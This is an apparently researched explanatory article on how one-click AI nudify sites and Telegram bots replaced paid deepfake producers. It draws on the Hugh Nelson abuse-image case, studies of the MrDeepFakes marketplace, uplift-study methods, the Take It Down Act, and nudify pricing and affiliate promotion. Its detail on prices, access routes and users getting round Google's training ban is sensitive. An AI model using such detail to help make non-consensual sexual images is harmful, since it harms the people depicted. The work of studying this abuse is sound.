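# How one-click AI tools changed abuse and fraud that once needed skilled producers

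## What skilled intermediaries did in abuse and fraud markets

A deepfake is a picture, video or voice recording that software has generated to resemble a real person. The word comes from a Reddit user, "u/deepfakes", who in November 2017 opened a forum for pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. Anyone who wanted such a video then had to learn to run the software or find someone who already knew how. Online fraud and hacking had long worked in a similar way, with a few technically skilled people serving many customers who lacked those skills. One-click tools have since made customers less dependent on skilled people. These services make the product from a simple input, such as one photo or a short voice clip, and require no skill from the user.

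Sexual deepfakes, synthetic sexual images or videos of real people who did not consent to them, have a long history of handmade forerunners. In 1862, obscene photomontages circulated in Rome that seemed to show Marie Sophie, the exiled queen of Naples, naked among cardinals and papal guards. Leonardi, in *Lens on Women and Politics*, reports the allegation that agitators for the rival Kingdom of Piedmont-Sardinia commissioned them to discredit her. According to The Conversation, the New York photographer Le Grange Brown, who had taken portraits of hundreds of society women, was accused in 1888 of selling pictures of "undraped women" in saloons; he had pasted women's heads onto naked bodies. Pessimists Archive's *The 1912 War on Fake Photos* mentions a gang that threatened in 1905 to circulate "indecent trick photographs". Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography*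 recounts that in the 1920s and 30s the New York Evening Graphic printed staged composites, many of them sexualised images of women, as genuine news pictures.

Making fake pornographic images used to take time and skill. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) trace the history from darkroom composites through Photoshop to generative AI, which they describe as making a niche or laborious practice widely accessible.

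### Requesters, producers and tool operators

A requester wants a harmful product or act but does not make it or carry it out. A producer has the skill to make it, and does so for pay or for standing in a community. In one British criminal case, the producer was Hugh Nelson, a 27-year-old from Bolton who used a 3D character generator to turn ordinary photographs of children into sexual abuse images. His requesters included people who knew the children and sent him the photographs. He charged £80 for a new "character" and £10 for each further image, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Paedophile Hugh Nelson who made AI child abuse images from real pictures* (2024). Greater Manchester Police first arrested Nelson in June 2023, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Man who used AI technology to create child sexual abuse images jailed*, and a judge at Bolton Crown Court later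 sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

Nelson was also a skilled intermediary: a producer on whom many requesters depend, and who can therefore limit, refuse or shape what gets made.

A tool operator runs a one-click tool and earns money from it. By early 2020, for example, several websites had copied a popular app that removed the clothes from pictures of women, and the owners of those copies were tool operators. Such services are now usually called nudify tools. Their owners need no contact with customers beyond the payment and never have to look at the photographs.

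*Analyzing the Commoditization of Deepfakes* (Volkert and Ajder, 2020), an early survey of the trade, covered hundreds of marketplaces, forums and chat rooms and divided the supply into open-source software, service platforms and marketplace sellers. The software was free to download, but most of it required some programming knowledge and a powerful graphics processor. Service platforms were websites that made deepfakes from customers' photos or videos for a fee. Marketplace sellers were individuals who advertised custom work on forums, message boards and freelance sites, and many of them settled terms in private messages. Both platforms and sellers relied on the free software, so they were largely selling the labour and equipment needed to run it.

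In this scheme, the sellers are producers and the platform owners are early tool operators, but the boundary between the two was blurred. Volkert and Ajder could not always tell whether a platform had automated the work or its owner ran the open-source programs by hand behind a web page. Both kinds of platform looked identical to customers, but only an automated one could take on a thousand orders in a night.

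Fraud was a small part of this market. Volkert and Ajder examined over 200 dark-web marketplaces, forums and channels and found one notable seller of deepfakes. Outside pornography, they saw no wide trade in deepfakes for crime or disinformation. They suggested that the freely available software produced results too poor to deceive anyone and that open advertising would have attracted the police, and both explanations may be true. Voice-cloning programs, which use a recording of a person to produce speech that sounds like them, were still rudimentary. Volkert and Ajder expected criminals to use cloned voices for deceptive phone calls once the quality improved.

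### What an intermediary does besides making the product

People went to intermediaries for their skill. In 2020 the popular deepfake programs came with tutorials and chat groups, so a determined amateur could learn to use them. But many people preferred to ask or pay someone else, and the forums attached to deepfake pornography sites had thousands of active members who discussed, requested and sold videos.

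A producer's working hours also limited output. Nelson admitted to earning about £5,000 in a year and a half, according to PetaPixel's *Man Jailed for 18 Years for Making AI-Generated Child Abuse Images* (2024). At his prices, that sum would buy either at most 500 images, fewer than one a day, or about 60 new characters. He may have made more without charging, but his paid output was roughly what one person at a computer could produce.

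Producers also refuse some requests and shape others. Most of the sellers Volkert and Ajder found on ordinary forums and freelance sites said openly that they would not make pornography or anything they considered malicious. This only partly protected targets, because other sellers openly advertised that work on message boards and Telegram, so a refused requester usually just had to search again. At least one intermediary, Nelson, pushed people towards worse acts than the ones they were paying for, and pleaded guilty to encouraging the rape of a child under 13.

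Finally, an intermediary gives police and platforms a person to pursue. Nelson gave himself away when he quoted his £80 price to an undercover officer in an online chatroom. Requesters run a similar risk, because they have to tell a stranger what they want. GovAI's *AI and Bomb Plots* applies similar reasoning to terrorism: police foil a large fraction of bomb plots, and future AI could make plotters harder to detect if they no longer had to contact others for support. This is only an analogy, and bomb plots attract far more police attention than faked images do. Removing a producer can also displace the harm to another place or method without reducing the total. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found signs of this after MrDeepFakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, closed in 2025.

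With a one-click tool, software supplies the skill, so the user no longer has to approach anybody. Computing power and price now limit output, as working hours once did. The operator can still choose to refuse, by writing a rule that binds every user at once. Police can still pursue the operator if they can reach one. The platform owners Volkert and Ajder identified included a university professor probably based in Japan, a technology entrepreneur in Russia and a hobbyist in China.

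### Counting incidents

These effects are easier to keep apart with a short equation:

**Incidents = people with a motive × participation × attempts per person × share of attempts completed**

Participation is the share of people with a motive who try. Harm is the number of incidents multiplied by their average severity. The equation is true by definition, and the disputes are about which term a new tool changes and by how much.

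Suppose that 10,000 people have a motive, one in a hundred of them makes two attempts, and half of the attempts succeed. That makes 100 incidents. A tool that makes every attempt succeed can only double the figure to 200. If a tool instead leaves the success rate unchanged but leads five people in a hundred to try, the figure rises to 500. For very difficult tasks, raising the success rate can have the larger effect, because a rate of one in a thousand has far more room to rise.

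The most similar published equation is in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the risk-research group SaferAI. They multiply the number of threat actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage from each success. They estimate actors and attempts separately because AI could strengthen the incentive to attack without making attacks faster, or make attacks faster without strengthening the incentive. They also ask their experts to consider whether AI entices less sophisticated people to start. The equation above has a separate term for that possibility because it splits the number of actors into motive and participation.

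In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the same group (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied its method to nine kinds of cyberattack and found that none of the four factors accounted for most of the added risk. The estimates come from experts and from language models standing in for experts, and the group advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Still, the result gives some reason not to look at success rates alone.

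A skilled intermediary limits how many requests succeed. If a producer can make 40 images a month, 40 per cent of 100 requests succeed, but only 10 per cent of 400 do. Extra demand only lengthens the queue. With a one-click tool, every additional request can become an incident, so a rise in participation that previously made no difference can now add to the total.

The producer in that example is the limiting step, the one that most restricts how often the whole chain of tasks succeeds. Suppose someone posting a parcel packs it properly nine times in ten but reaches the post office before closing time only one time in five. If the two are independent, a properly packed parcel goes off on 18 per cent of occasions. Flawless packing would raise that to 20 per cent, while a courier who collected from the door nine times in ten would instead raise it to 81 per cent. Similarly, an AI system may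 change very little about a crime unless it improves the limiting step, where the effect may be very large.

The terms also affect one another. People who start committing abuse or fraud because a tool makes it easy may be less persistent than those who did so when it was harder, do less damage each time, or choose different victims. Harm may therefore not rise in proportion to the number of incidents.

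### Uplift studies and the people who would not otherwise try

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. An uplift study is an experiment that measures this by comparing people given an AI system with people who have only other resources, usually the internet. The comparison group's resources are the baseline. The evaluation group METR (2026) describes a typical design, from a trial with the research organisation Active Site. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to an AI group or an internet-only group, and both groups spent eight weeks on basic laboratory tasks. The AI group was not significantly better at completing the core tasks from end to end.

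Sources use these terms differently, which matters when comparing results. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift, the UK AI Safety Institute applies the term to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the comparison group's situation the control condition and keep "baseline" for reference points across studies or over time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, warns that search engines now have AI built in, so an internet-only group may still get some AI help.

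Abuse markets also complicate the baseline, because the internet has long had producers for hire. For a requester who could pay Nelson £80, a one-click tool adds little to what they can obtain. It changes the price, the wait and the need to confide in a stranger, but a test of ability measures none of these.

A study that measures only completion can miss a change in participation because everyone in it has already agreed to try. The researchers recruit the participants, set the task and often pay for success. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists who had run such studies, and they pointed out that researchers cannot recruit real threat actors. Students or professionals with different motives and constraints stand in for them. Such a trial could find that AI users and internet users succeed equally often, even if the speed and privacy of AI draw in people outside the laboratory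 who would otherwise never have tried.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, deals with this by estimating ability and willingness separately. In his scenario of much more capable AI, the share of science and engineering graduates able to do the laboratory work rises from about 1 to about 11 per cent, and the share of capable graduates who would try in a given year doubles. A trial could test the first estimate, but the doubling rests on judgement because nobody can run an experiment on who decides to become a terrorist.

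Completion trials are still useful. If almost nobody can finish a task, incidents stay near zero however many people attempt it, so a trial that shows this is reassuring. Such trials are most informative when the work is hard and least informative when a producer was already selling the result.

Sexual deepfakes, cloned voices and cybercrime services provide evidence that laboratory trials cannot, because the tools have already reached the public. Did incidents increase once requesters no longer needed a producer, and which term of the equation accounts for any increase? Did the harm change in who commits it, whom they target or how severe it is? What should uplift studies measure if a tool's largest effect may be on people who would otherwise have done nothing?

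## MrDeepFakes, a marketplace with few skilled sellers

MrDeepFakes was a website for sexual deepfakes, mostly of famous women, that ran from February 2018 to May 2025. Visitors could watch the videos for free, and members could use the site's forum to learn how to make them or to pay someone else to make one. Much of this happened in public, so researchers could count the requesters and producers and read what they wrote to one another.

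### From a banned forum to a marketplace

MrDeepFakes grew out of r/deepfakes, the Reddit forum that gave deepfakes their name. Reddit removed the forum in early February 2018, and Twitter and Discord acted against similar communities. MrDeepFakes opened eight days after the Reddit ban, according to *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023), which compared about 1,200 archived threads from the old forum with more than 5,000 from the new one.

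The ban reduced public discussion. From January 2020 to August 2021 the MrDeepFakes forum received about 725 posts a month, less than a tenth of what r/deepfakes had received in its busiest month. But requests for paid work increased. Timmerman and colleagues found 14 requests for a paid deepfake in the roughly two months of r/deepfakes they could recover, or about seven a month. In August 2021, members of the new site opened 70 threads in its section for paid requests. The ban may have dispersed people who were only curious and left a smaller, more committed group with a fixed place to trade. However, the software also improved in those years, and the Reddit archive lacks many deleted posts.

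Some members wrote that making pornography of a person without consent was wrong, while others replied that a fake video injures nobody or that people had been pasting faces onto bodies for decades. Those who discussed using deepfakes for fraud opposed it, partly because they feared new laws. Members expected every other platform to expel them, so many regarded MrDeepFakes as the only place to learn to make deepfakes. Timmerman and colleagues see this as a drawback of the ban, because people who wanted to learn face-swapping for film work had to learn it among customers for sexual deepfakes.

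### What a face-swap video demanded

Han, Li and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of the site in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*. In October and November 2023 they used an automated browser to copy the site's public pages, collecting details of 42,986 videos, 8,198 forum threads and about 611,000 member profiles. They did not download videos or contact members, and they could not see private messages, where members settled most prices.

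They also read 25 of the forum's guides and tutorial threads and found three main obstacles for anyone making a video. The first was getting the pictures. The software had to learn a particular face from thousands of images showing it from many angles and with many expressions, and somebody had to collect and clean them. Members freely shared the collections they had already made, but few would build one for a new person. Of 326 threads that asked for a new collection, only 8 per cent received a link to one.

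The other two obstacles were difficult software and the need for a powerful graphics card, which Volkert and Ajder had noted in 2020. Half of all threads in the sections on sexual deepfake videos dealt with technical problems. Members without a good enough card rented computing power or used a free Google service. Google banned deepfake training on the service in May 2022, after which some members found ways around the ban and others reported repeated interruptions. Han and colleagues judge that such bans do not end the abuse but may make it difficult enough to turn away less capable creators.

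A patient beginner could still learn to make deepfakes. Four in five questions on the forum received an answer, half of those within about three and a half hours, and accounts less than 45 days old had started 39 per cent of the question threads. The need for pictures was harder to overcome, and it made some people easier to target than others. Actors have hours of well-lit footage online, which a former classmate usually lacks. Of the 1,942 people who appeared most often, 58 per cent were actors, and Han and colleagues suggest that the supply of good footage is part of the reason.

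### Few uploaders and few requesters

By November 2023 the site's videos depicted 3,803 people and had drawn more than 1.5 billion views. Only 1,880 accounts had uploaded a video, and 657 of them had posted over 95 per cent of the videos. Women made up 95 per cent of the most depicted people. The ten most frequent targets each appeared in 400 to 900 videos, while over 40 per cent of all targets appeared in just one.

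The paid market was small compared with the site's collection of videos. Han and colleagues counted 830 paid requests from 707 requesters, so fewer than one account in 800 had publicly offered money for a video. Another 411 threads asked for free work. Even if every public request had led to a video, requests would account for only about 3 per cent of the collection. Private commissions would raise that share by an unknown amount, but producers probably chose most of the targets themselves, guided by what their audience wanted to watch.

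Around 228 members replied to requests, and 10 to 15 of them wrote a disproportionate share of the replies. One seller answered 531 requests. Many of these answers were stock messages inviting the requester to a private chat, so they are better evidence of advertising than of finished work.

On MrDeepFakes, 95 per cent of paid requests received a reply, typically within 16 hours, and the average paid request drew 2.6 replies. Sellers were competing for customers rather than rationing their time. The scarcity of skill probably limited the trade at an earlier stage, because the price and inconvenience put people off asking at all, so its main effect in the equation was on participation. Even so, demand was rising, and public requests had more than tripled since 2021.

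Sellers advertised an average price of $87.50, close to the £80 that Hugh Nelson charged for a new character. About a third of the quoted prices were $100 or more, and an eighth were $200 or more. Only 58 posts named a price, so these figures are rough. The lowest and highest prices are also poor guides to what videos usually sold for. The lowest, $1, was for a one-minute video made in half an hour, with the most difficult kind of scene excluded. The highest, $1,500, was a moderator's guess at what a film-effects professional would charge for a scene that the moderator thought AI could not produce. Requesters were willing to pay more for videos with several targets or awkward camera angles, and for male targets, because fewer collections of men's faces existed.

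### What the sellers refused

On paper, the site allowed only celebrity targets, defined as people with at least 200,000 followers on TikTok or 100,000 on Instagram, YouTube, Twitter or Twitch. The rules also banned targets under 18 and scenes of rape, abuse or humiliation.

Han and colleagues looked up the 1,942 most depicted people and found that 271 (14 per cent) fell far below the follower thresholds, including 29 for whom they found no online presence. The true share of people below the thresholds could be higher, because the check left out the least depicted half of the targets, where obscure people are most likely to be. It could also be lower, because some people may have deleted their accounts after the videos appeared. Two uploaders had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newsreaders, who had small followings or none. A search for terms linked to violence and humiliation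 returned 1,017 videos.

The requests are better evidence of whether sellers refused work, because each requester had to ask someone who could say no. Han and colleagues read a random sample of 263 paid requests. In 11 per cent the requester did not name the target, and eight of these said that the target was not a celebrity. Two concerned people the requesters knew, a girl one of them "liked" and the other's partner. Verified creators, the sellers with the site's badge of trust, replied to both. The second requester later thanked a seller for delivering within a week from a few photos, so that request appears to have been fulfilled. Another post seemed to ask for a sexual image of two boys. Nobody replied to it publicly, and no moderator removed it.

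To get a verified badge, creators had to prove that they made their own videos, describe their process, and have three videos on the site and no warnings from moderators. Staff therefore tested skill and standing among members much more than judgement about targets. Verified creators' uploads skipped the review that other uploads were supposed to go through. Two of the verified creators who sold their services were also moderators, so some of the people enforcing the rules earned money from the trade.

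Some sellers had scruples. When one requester asked for a deepfake of himself, a moderator warned him that certain creators would want proof of identity first. But a public request reaches every seller at once, and the requester needs only one to accept. If 20 sellers see a request and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of refusing it, the chance that all 20 refuse is about 12 per cent (0.9^20). Under those assumptions, most requesters would find a seller even though most sellers would refuse them. Programmers' refusals were no more effective. The developers of one face-swap program would not acknowledge sexual uses, and members preferred a rival program whose developer had no objection to them.

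Yet only eight of the 263 sampled requests said openly that the target was not a celebrity. The celebrity rule may have discouraged public requests, and some people may have asked in private messages instead. Ordinary obstacles probably did more to keep the number low. A requester had to find a good set of photographs, pay perhaps $90 and tell a stranger about the target. A one-click tool removes most of these obstacles, whereas sellers' refusals seem to have protected few people.

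### Cheap fakes below costly custom work

By 2023 members could see the market dividing. Some new programs needed very little material, and some of their developers claimed that a single picture of a face was enough. Of the 141 code repositories that members had linked to, 17 were of this kind. The results were passable for simple scenes and poor when the face was turned or partly covered. Apps that swapped faces or removed clothes at the press of a button served the same demand for quick, cheap results.

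The established sellers considered their work better than this. A moderator who also sold videos warned requesters that fakes offered for $10 to $50 "can't possibly deliver quality". The moderator had a financial interest in saying so, but the complaint about quality was valid. Han and colleagues describe a market with two tiers, with "cheapfakes" at the bottom and custom work that its makers called art at the top. Another community leader wrote that AI had made it harder to earn money from fakes, but saw new opportunities in targets who were not celebrities.

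The lower tier may matter more for the people depicted. Sellers charged for quality, but viewers often know that a video is fake, and earlier research cited by Han and colleagues found that the distress, lost reputation and financial damage do not depend on how realistic it is. A requester who wants to humiliate someone he knows can therefore make do with a cheap product, and he is also the least likely to have thousands of pictures of the target.

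### The closure of MrDeepFakes

On 5 May 2025 the site's videos and forums disappeared. A notice said that "a critical service provider has terminated service permanently", that data loss had made it impossible to continue and that the site would not relaunch, as NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) and 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reported. The provider's identity and reasons are not public. It may have been responding to the Take It Down Act, which the US House of Representatives had passed a week earlier, on 28 April, and President Trump signed on 19 May. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people, real or synthetic, without their consent.

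Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tried to measure how the closure and the Act affected activity elsewhere. Nobody can observe 2025 without those two events, so they used a technique called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened.

1. They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 in the deepfake sections of three other sites. One was 4chan, where most threads in the section they studied open with a request for a sexual deepfake. They call the other two, both pornography sites, Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them.
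2. They made the same counts for other sections of each site, which carried other kinds of pornography.
3. For each deepfake section, they found the weighted mix of other sections that had tracked it most closely before 28 April.
4. They carried that mix forward for 23 weeks as an estimate of what the deepfake section would have done without the two events. The effect is the gap between the estimate and the actual count.

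Suppose a deepfake section had 1,600 posts a week before the events, and two other sections had 1,000 and 2,000. Adding 40 per cent of the smaller section's count to 60 per cent of the larger one's also gives 1,600. If those two sections later rise to 1,100 and 2,100, the same mix predicts 1,700 for the deepfake section. If it actually has 2,400, the effect is 700 posts a week.

To check whether chance could produce such a gap, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the events had been aimed at that one. They then ranked all the sections by how much worse the estimate fitted after the date than before it. Chance alone would rank the deepfake section first of 27 about one time in 27. They also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who had not posted in the previous two months.

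| Site and section | Weekly measure | Average gap from the estimate | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | New contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
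| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |

The gaps are large for Website A and 4chan. Website A's section averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week over the whole period, so its gap is about half of normal traffic. The gap is about a third of normal traffic on 4chan and about a ninth in Website B's AI-generated section. The last two rows are consistent with no effect. Website B's users choose their own labels, so the apparent fall in celebrity posts could also come from people dropping a label that had begun to look risky. The 4chan result ranks first, but with only nine comparison sections, it could rank first by chance one time in ten.

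The study cannot separate the Act's share of these effects from the closure's, because the two events came a week apart, the counts are weekly, and all three sites were exposed to both. If the provider left because of the vote, the closure was partly an effect of the Act. Other events happened around the same time. Website A's rise began in mid-March, around the time of a British deadline that required sites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the starting date back to 16 March, they found nearly the same gap, 763 posts a week. An incident also took 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, so its recovery overlaps with the first weeks after the vote.

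The comparison also assumes that, without the new law and the closure, activity in the deepfake sections would have kept following the same trend as other pornography. That may be wrong, because AI image tools were improving and spreading throughout 2025, which would have increased activity in the deepfake sections but in few of the others. The close match before April gives the assumption some support, but it covers only about 25 weeks. The study is therefore stronger evidence that activity did not fall than that the closure made it rise.

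Uploaders who moved from MrDeepFakes probably don't account for the whole increase at Website A. MrDeepFakes had gained an average of about 145 videos a week on its way to 43,000, while Website A's section alone ran 737 posts a week above the estimate. The comparison is rough, because uploads to MrDeepFakes sped up in its later years and a post on Website A may hold a single picture. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a precedent from 2018, when Congress passed two bills against sex trafficking and two large sites for sex advertisements closed. Within months, advertisements and visitors had increased at offshore sites.

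### The Take It Down Act since May 2026

The study ended in September 2025, when only the criminal part of the Act was in force. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to request removal of intimate images. Since then, they have had to delete such an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty and can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The duty covers websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for users' own content, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

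The study's three sites suggest where the duty will be hard to apply. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no way to request removals from Website A, whose registration and hosting records point to Belize. 4chan accepts requests, but its posts disappear within days, often before anyone could act on a complaint. Website B appears to comply with requests, and its administrators keep a list of more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material they will not host.

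Before the deadline, the FTC sent letters reminding Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, X and other companies to comply with the Take It Down Act, as ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* reported. The day after the deadline, it warned 12 nudify sites, as JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply* (2026) reported. The FTC faulted those sites for giving people no way to request removal, but said this was not a formal finding that they had broken the law. In September 2026 it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a guide for people whose requests had gone unanswered for 48 hours. The FTC does not appear to have sued any platform under the Act by early December.

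Prosecutors have used the law's criminal provisions. Developments Today's *A federal anti-deepfake regime is moving from statute to platform enforcement* relays a report that the first person convicted was a 37-year-old man from Columbus, Ohio, who had used more than 120 AI platforms and models. If that is right, he had many tools to choose from and little need for a skilled producer.

The Act's criminal provisions cover publishing or threatening to publish an intimate image, and its removal duty covers only images already on a platform. These rules suited MrDeepFakes, where producers posted their work for a large audience. They fit nudify tools less well, because a user may keep the picture or send it privately to a few friends. Until someone posts it on a public site, the target may not know it exists, and platforms have no post to remove.

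## Nudify websites and Telegram bots

DeepNude, a program that customers ran on their own computers, was the first nudify tool to become widely known. Its developer released it in June 2019 and withdrew it within days of the first press reports, but copies continued to circulate. DeepNude worked only on female bodies because its developer had trained it only on pictures of women, according to *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research charity.

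Later tools ran on the operator's computers. In 2020 Sensity, a company that detects deepfakes, described a bot on the messaging app Telegram that returned a fake nude when a user sent it a photo. By that summer, users had publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women. By 2023 the trade had moved to the web. The research company Graphika counted 34 providers whose sites attracted over 24 million unique visitors in one month. Spam links to these services on Reddit, X and other platforms had increased by more than 2,000 per cent since the start of that year.

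The market is now larger. In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 websites where a user could upload a picture of a real person and get a sexualised image or video. Together they had about 40.1 million unique visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026, and the busiest site had over 9 million. The institute also identified at least 36 Telegram bots that made such pictures, and two Telegram channels that distributed the results to around 74,000 members each.

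These services remove the three obstacles that Han and colleagues found on MrDeepFakes. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, dates the change to 2023, when general-purpose AI models made it easy to target any woman using a single picture of her. A former classmate with a social media profile is now almost as easy to target as an actor.

### What $100 buys

*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examines the terms of business of nudify sites. The researchers collected site names from campaign groups and from articles that rank nudify sites until further searching turned up nothing new. They found 24 sites, 20 of which were still online in July 2024. They went through each of the 20 as a new customer would, from the home page to the attempt to delete an account, and recorded what they saw at each step. Two researchers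 assessed the first ten sites separately and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), and one of them assessed the other ten alone. For ethical reasons they uploaded no photos, so the results describe what the sites advertised and not how well the tools worked.

All 20 sites charged for their services. Fourteen offered something for free, and eight of those would undress a photo but blurred or watermarked the result until the customer paid. Most sold subscriptions that included a set number of pictures, and more expensive plans added extras such as faster service, better quality or watermark removal. Nine could depict the person in the photo in a sexual act. On the cheapest paid plans of the 19 automated sites, a picture cost between $0.06 and $1.00, averaging $0.31. On the twentieth site, customers hired an "expert" who used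 AI tools offline and charged $20 for each undressed picture.

| Product | Price | Number for $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Custom face-swap video from a MrDeepFakes seller (2023 average) | $87.50 | 1 |
| Picture undressed by a hired expert (2024) | $20.00 | 5 |
| Picture from a one-click tool, dearest site (2024) | $1.00 | 100 |
| Picture from a one-click tool, average (2024) | $0.31 | about 320 |
| Picture from a one-click tool, cheapest site (2024) | $0.06 | over 1,600 |

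Comparing one video with 1,600 pictures exaggerates the fall in price because the products differ. A face-swap video has thousands of frames, and its producer fitted a particular face to a scene the requester could choose. A nudify tool makes a single still and guesses at the body under the clothes, which would not have satisfied someone who wanted the video. Hiring an expert to make the same kind of still is a fairer comparison. One-click tools were about 65 times cheaper than the expert on average, and 20 times cheaper at the most expensive site. However, the expert's price comes from one site, which may have charged far more than its rivals.

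Videos have since become cheap too. In 2025, Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* described a growing number of sites that could turn one photo into a short explicit clip. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that prices on Telegram generally start at around $1 for both pictures and videos, and that more advanced features cost more. A customer with $100 might therefore get dozens of short clips, chosen from a menu of scenes. Picture prices seem to have changed little since the 2024 audit, and most sites in the 2026 study charged between 10 and 50 cents.

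The price of the first picture probably affects how many people use these tools more than the average price does, and the first picture is now often free. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports a December 2026 test of ten nudify sites with a photorealistic image of a nonexistent person. Eight sites started to undress the image without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. A user who is merely curious, or briefly angry with someone, can now see a result before deciding whether to pay.

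### Promoters who look for customers

Nudify sites pay other people to find customers, whereas sellers on MrDeepFakes mostly waited for requests. Eight of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined ran affiliate programmes, in which a promoter earns a share of what new customers spend. Disclosed shares ranged from 25 to 50 per cent. Five sites also gave ordinary users two or three free pictures for each new user they brought in.

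One large site advertises that it has paid its affiliates $2.6 million, at up to 40 per cent of revenue. If that is true, they brought in at least $6.5 million in sales. Patane could not verify the claim for *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a 2026 Graphika report, and the site has a reason to exaggerate when recruiting affiliates.

Commissions help to explain why the tools are so easy to find. When researchers from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched for nudify apps on Google, Bing and Yahoo, links to such tools appeared on the first page of results. Many came from articles that ranked the "best" services, some of them on unrelated websites, including one about crochet. Six AI chatbots refused the same request. The institute also broke down the 161 million visits that the ten busiest sites received between December 2025 and February 2026:

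| Route to the site | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| Direct (for example, typing the address or using a bookmark) | 52.5% |
| Search engines | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 16.1% |
| Social media | 3.6% |
| Display advertising | 2.7% |

Social media's small share still amounted to 5.8 million visits, with YouTube and X sending the most. The share may understate social media's influence, because someone who saw a tool on TikTok and later typed in its address would count as a direct visitor. One TikTok post suggested uploading a photo of "your crush".

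Some promotion reaches very few people. Patane found about 45,000 accounts on X, very likely automated, that posted more than 74,000 messages for a single service between April 2025 and February 2026. The most active accounts had almost no followers, and few people responded. Promoters also planted advertisements in PDF files on dozens of university and government websites. Search engines rank these sites highly, so the files appeared higher in search results. Such methods cost almost nothing, so the amount of spam is a poor guide to the number of customers.

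Other promoters of nudify tools also suggest whom to target. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. It found 22 members on "gateway sites", which put a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudify tool. People may reach these pages just by searching for a politician's name. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online.

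### Visitors, pictures and revenue

The traffic figures show a large market, but they are weak evidence of its growth. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's 2026 count of monthly visitors was two-thirds higher than Graphika's 2023 count. However, Graphika counted providers, which may each own several sites, while the Institute counted sites and included face-swap services and image editors with poor safeguards. The Institute had no traffic data for 21 of its 181 sites. Anyone who used several sites may be counted more than once in both totals. The 2026 figures come from SimilarWeb, an analytics company that models traffic rather than observing it directly.

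Estimates of traffic to the ten leading sites differ widely even over short periods. Indicator counted just over 10 million visits to its ten sites in October 2025, while the institute's ten averaged about 54 million a month from December. Traffic is unlikely to have grown fivefold in two months, so most of the gap probably comes from the choice of sites. That choice may also affect the total of more than 38 million visits that Mantzarlis reported for the ten most-visited sites in October 2026.

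Following the same sites over time gives a better idea of the trend. Traffic to the ten sites Indicator tracked grew by 4 per cent in the six months to October 2025. One of the sites that appear most often in press reports had 1.98 million visits that October, more than twice its monthly average for December 2024 to May 2025, though it may have taken customers from rivals.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many pictures these visits produce. Many visitors leave without making one, while some make hundreds. If one in a thousand of the 40 million monthly visitors made a single picture, the sites would produce 40,000 a month, and if one in five did, 8 million. Even the lower figure is close to the 43,000 videos that MrDeepFakes collected in almost six years. An unknown share of the pictures would show the users themselves, consenting partners or invented people, and would not count as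 abuse.

Revenue figures also leave the number of pictures uncertain. Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 sites in 2025 for *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* and estimated the industry's turnover at up to $36 million a year, which they believe is the first such estimate. That figure is the top of a modelled range and does not come from company accounts. At the average price of 31 cents a picture found by Gibson and colleagues, $36 million would buy about 116 million pictures. It would buy 36 million at $1 each and 600 million at 6 cents. Free pictures would add to these numbers, while videos and unused credits would reduce them.

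All these estimates are far above what producers like Hugh Nelson could have made by hand, but they are too rough to show whether the number of incidents rose tenfold or a thousandfold.

### Who replaced the producers

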